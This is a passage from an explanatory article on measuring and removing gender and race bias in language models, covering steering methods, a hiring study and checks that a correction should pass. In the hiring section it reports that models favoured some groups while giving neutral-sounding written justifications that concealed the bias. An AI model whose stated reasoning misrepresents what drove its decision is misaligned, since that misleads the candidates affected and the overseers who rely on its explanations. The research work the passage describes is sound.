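
A mild correction removed about 40% of Qwen's bias with only minor side effects. At full strength, the correction almost eliminated Qwen's overall gap, but 8.7 points of bias per occupation remained and the model misidentified one person in five on the clear images. Prompting the models to avoid bias made little difference in most of the image models, and in Llama 3.2 11B it raised the bias from 30.2 to 39.2.

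Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested text models on sentences where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On Qwen2.5-3B, DSO at full strength cut the bias per occupation from 60.4 to 5.9 points, but the model also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of the clear sentences, up from 13.6%. Reported accuracy on clear sentences rose from 88.5% to 99.7%, but this must cover only the sentences the model answered, because 99.7% and 45.6% add up to more than 100%. Counting all the clear sentences, the share it got right fell from about 76% to 54%. On Qwen2.5-7B, bias fell from 53.5 to 6.6 points with a much smaller drop in the share of correct answers, from about 87% to 82%.

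### Restoring the identity a user has stated

DSO makes a model's choices independent of gender, but sometimes a model should take a user's stated gender into account. If a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, the model shouldn't start treating him as a woman. *Reading Between the Prompts* tested for this error with 14,000 simulated conversations on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some of them, the user stated an age, gender, race or social class and then spent six rounds discussing food, hobbies or other topics that people associate with a different group. In all three models, stereotyped topics could override the gender the user had stated.

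To correct this, the researchers trained a probe to read the user's identity from the activations. By the middle layers, it classified the users' introductions perfectly. They used the probe's weights as a steering direction and moved the activations towards the identity the user had given. This countered the effect of the stereotyped topics on how the model represented the user.

Moving activations along a probe's own weights will almost certainly change what that probe detects, so a stricter test would use the model's answers or a separately trained probe. Anyone using the method also has to specify which identity to restore. When a user hasn't stated one, a sensible target would be the "no information" category, which the researchers included when they trained the probe. The same target would suit the default assistant, which has no stated gender, if it turned out to represent itself as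 a woman or a man.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

A hiring model shouldn't use a candidate's race or gender at all. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) begins by showing that prompts alone don't prevent this. Models given only a résumé and a short prompt warning against discrimination showed almost no bias. When the prompt also included details that a real employer might add, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for identical résumés differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

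The internal correction works on open models. For gender, the researchers proceed in three steps at each layer:

1. Average the activations for texts about men and texts about women, subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by its standard deviation. Scale the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$.
2. Find how far each group's average extends along $u$, and take the midpoint $b$.
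3. Move every activation $h$ to that midpoint while the model reads and answers:
$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$$

They do the same for race. If men average 7 along the gender direction and women average 3, the edit sets every candidate to 5. Deleting the component would set everyone to 0, a value typical of neither group. In preliminary tests, deletion badly damaged some models, and Gemma-3 could no longer give valid answers.

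The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. The average interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

The directions came from short, artificial scenarios, but the edit worked on real résumés, even those with no names, where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Some of the colleges were historically Black, such as Howard and Morehouse, and others were mostly white, such as Georgetown and Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college might also suggest prestige or region, but an edit along a race direction would be less likely to help if those were the main cause of the bias.

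Researchers could also apply the same edit to the assistant's own character, holding its activations at the midpoint of the gender direction to see whether its manner changes.

### Checks a correction should pass

The first check is to measure the bias in each occupation and average the absolute values, so that opposite biases don't cancel. This needs a fairly large sample, because absolute values make random error look like bias. With 100 choices per occupation, a perfectly fair model would still show an average bias of about 8 points. A researcher can estimate this baseline by simulating a fair model with the same number of choices.

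A correction should also work on tasks it wasn't built for. Contrastive activation addition cut Qwen2.5-3B's bias on pronouns from 60.4 to 34.1 points, but hardly helped the version that takes images. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two small models. It roughly halved the bias but worked poorly with new prompt templates. For a persona, these tasks should include conversations where gender is irrelevant and conversations where the user has stated it.

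Capability tests need to count refusals and invalid answers as well as mistakes. One method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested on Llama-3.2-3B lowered bias from 58.5 to 49.4 points, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 51.2% to 10.9%. A broken model can look less biased because its answers no longer depend on the question.

Finally, the researcher should check whether the attribute can still be recovered from the edited activations. Karvonen and Marks describe earlier work on a method called LEACE, which showed that no linear classifier can recover an attribute if the groups have identical average activations. Their own edit doesn't guarantee identical averages, because dividing by the standard deviations tilts the direction it removes away from the plain difference between the groups. For example, if the averages differ by (4, 2) and the standard deviations are 4 and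 1, the edit removes the difference along (1, 2) but leaves a difference of (2.4, −1.2), which a new probe could use.

Some remaining information isn't necessarily a failure, since the hiring decisions still became much fairer. But another task might use it, so the researcher should test for it by training a new linear probe on the edited activations, and then a more flexible classifier. It's also worth checking role vectors for the kind of clusters that survived debiasing in word embeddings, such as "nurse" remaining closer to "receptionist" than to "carpenter".
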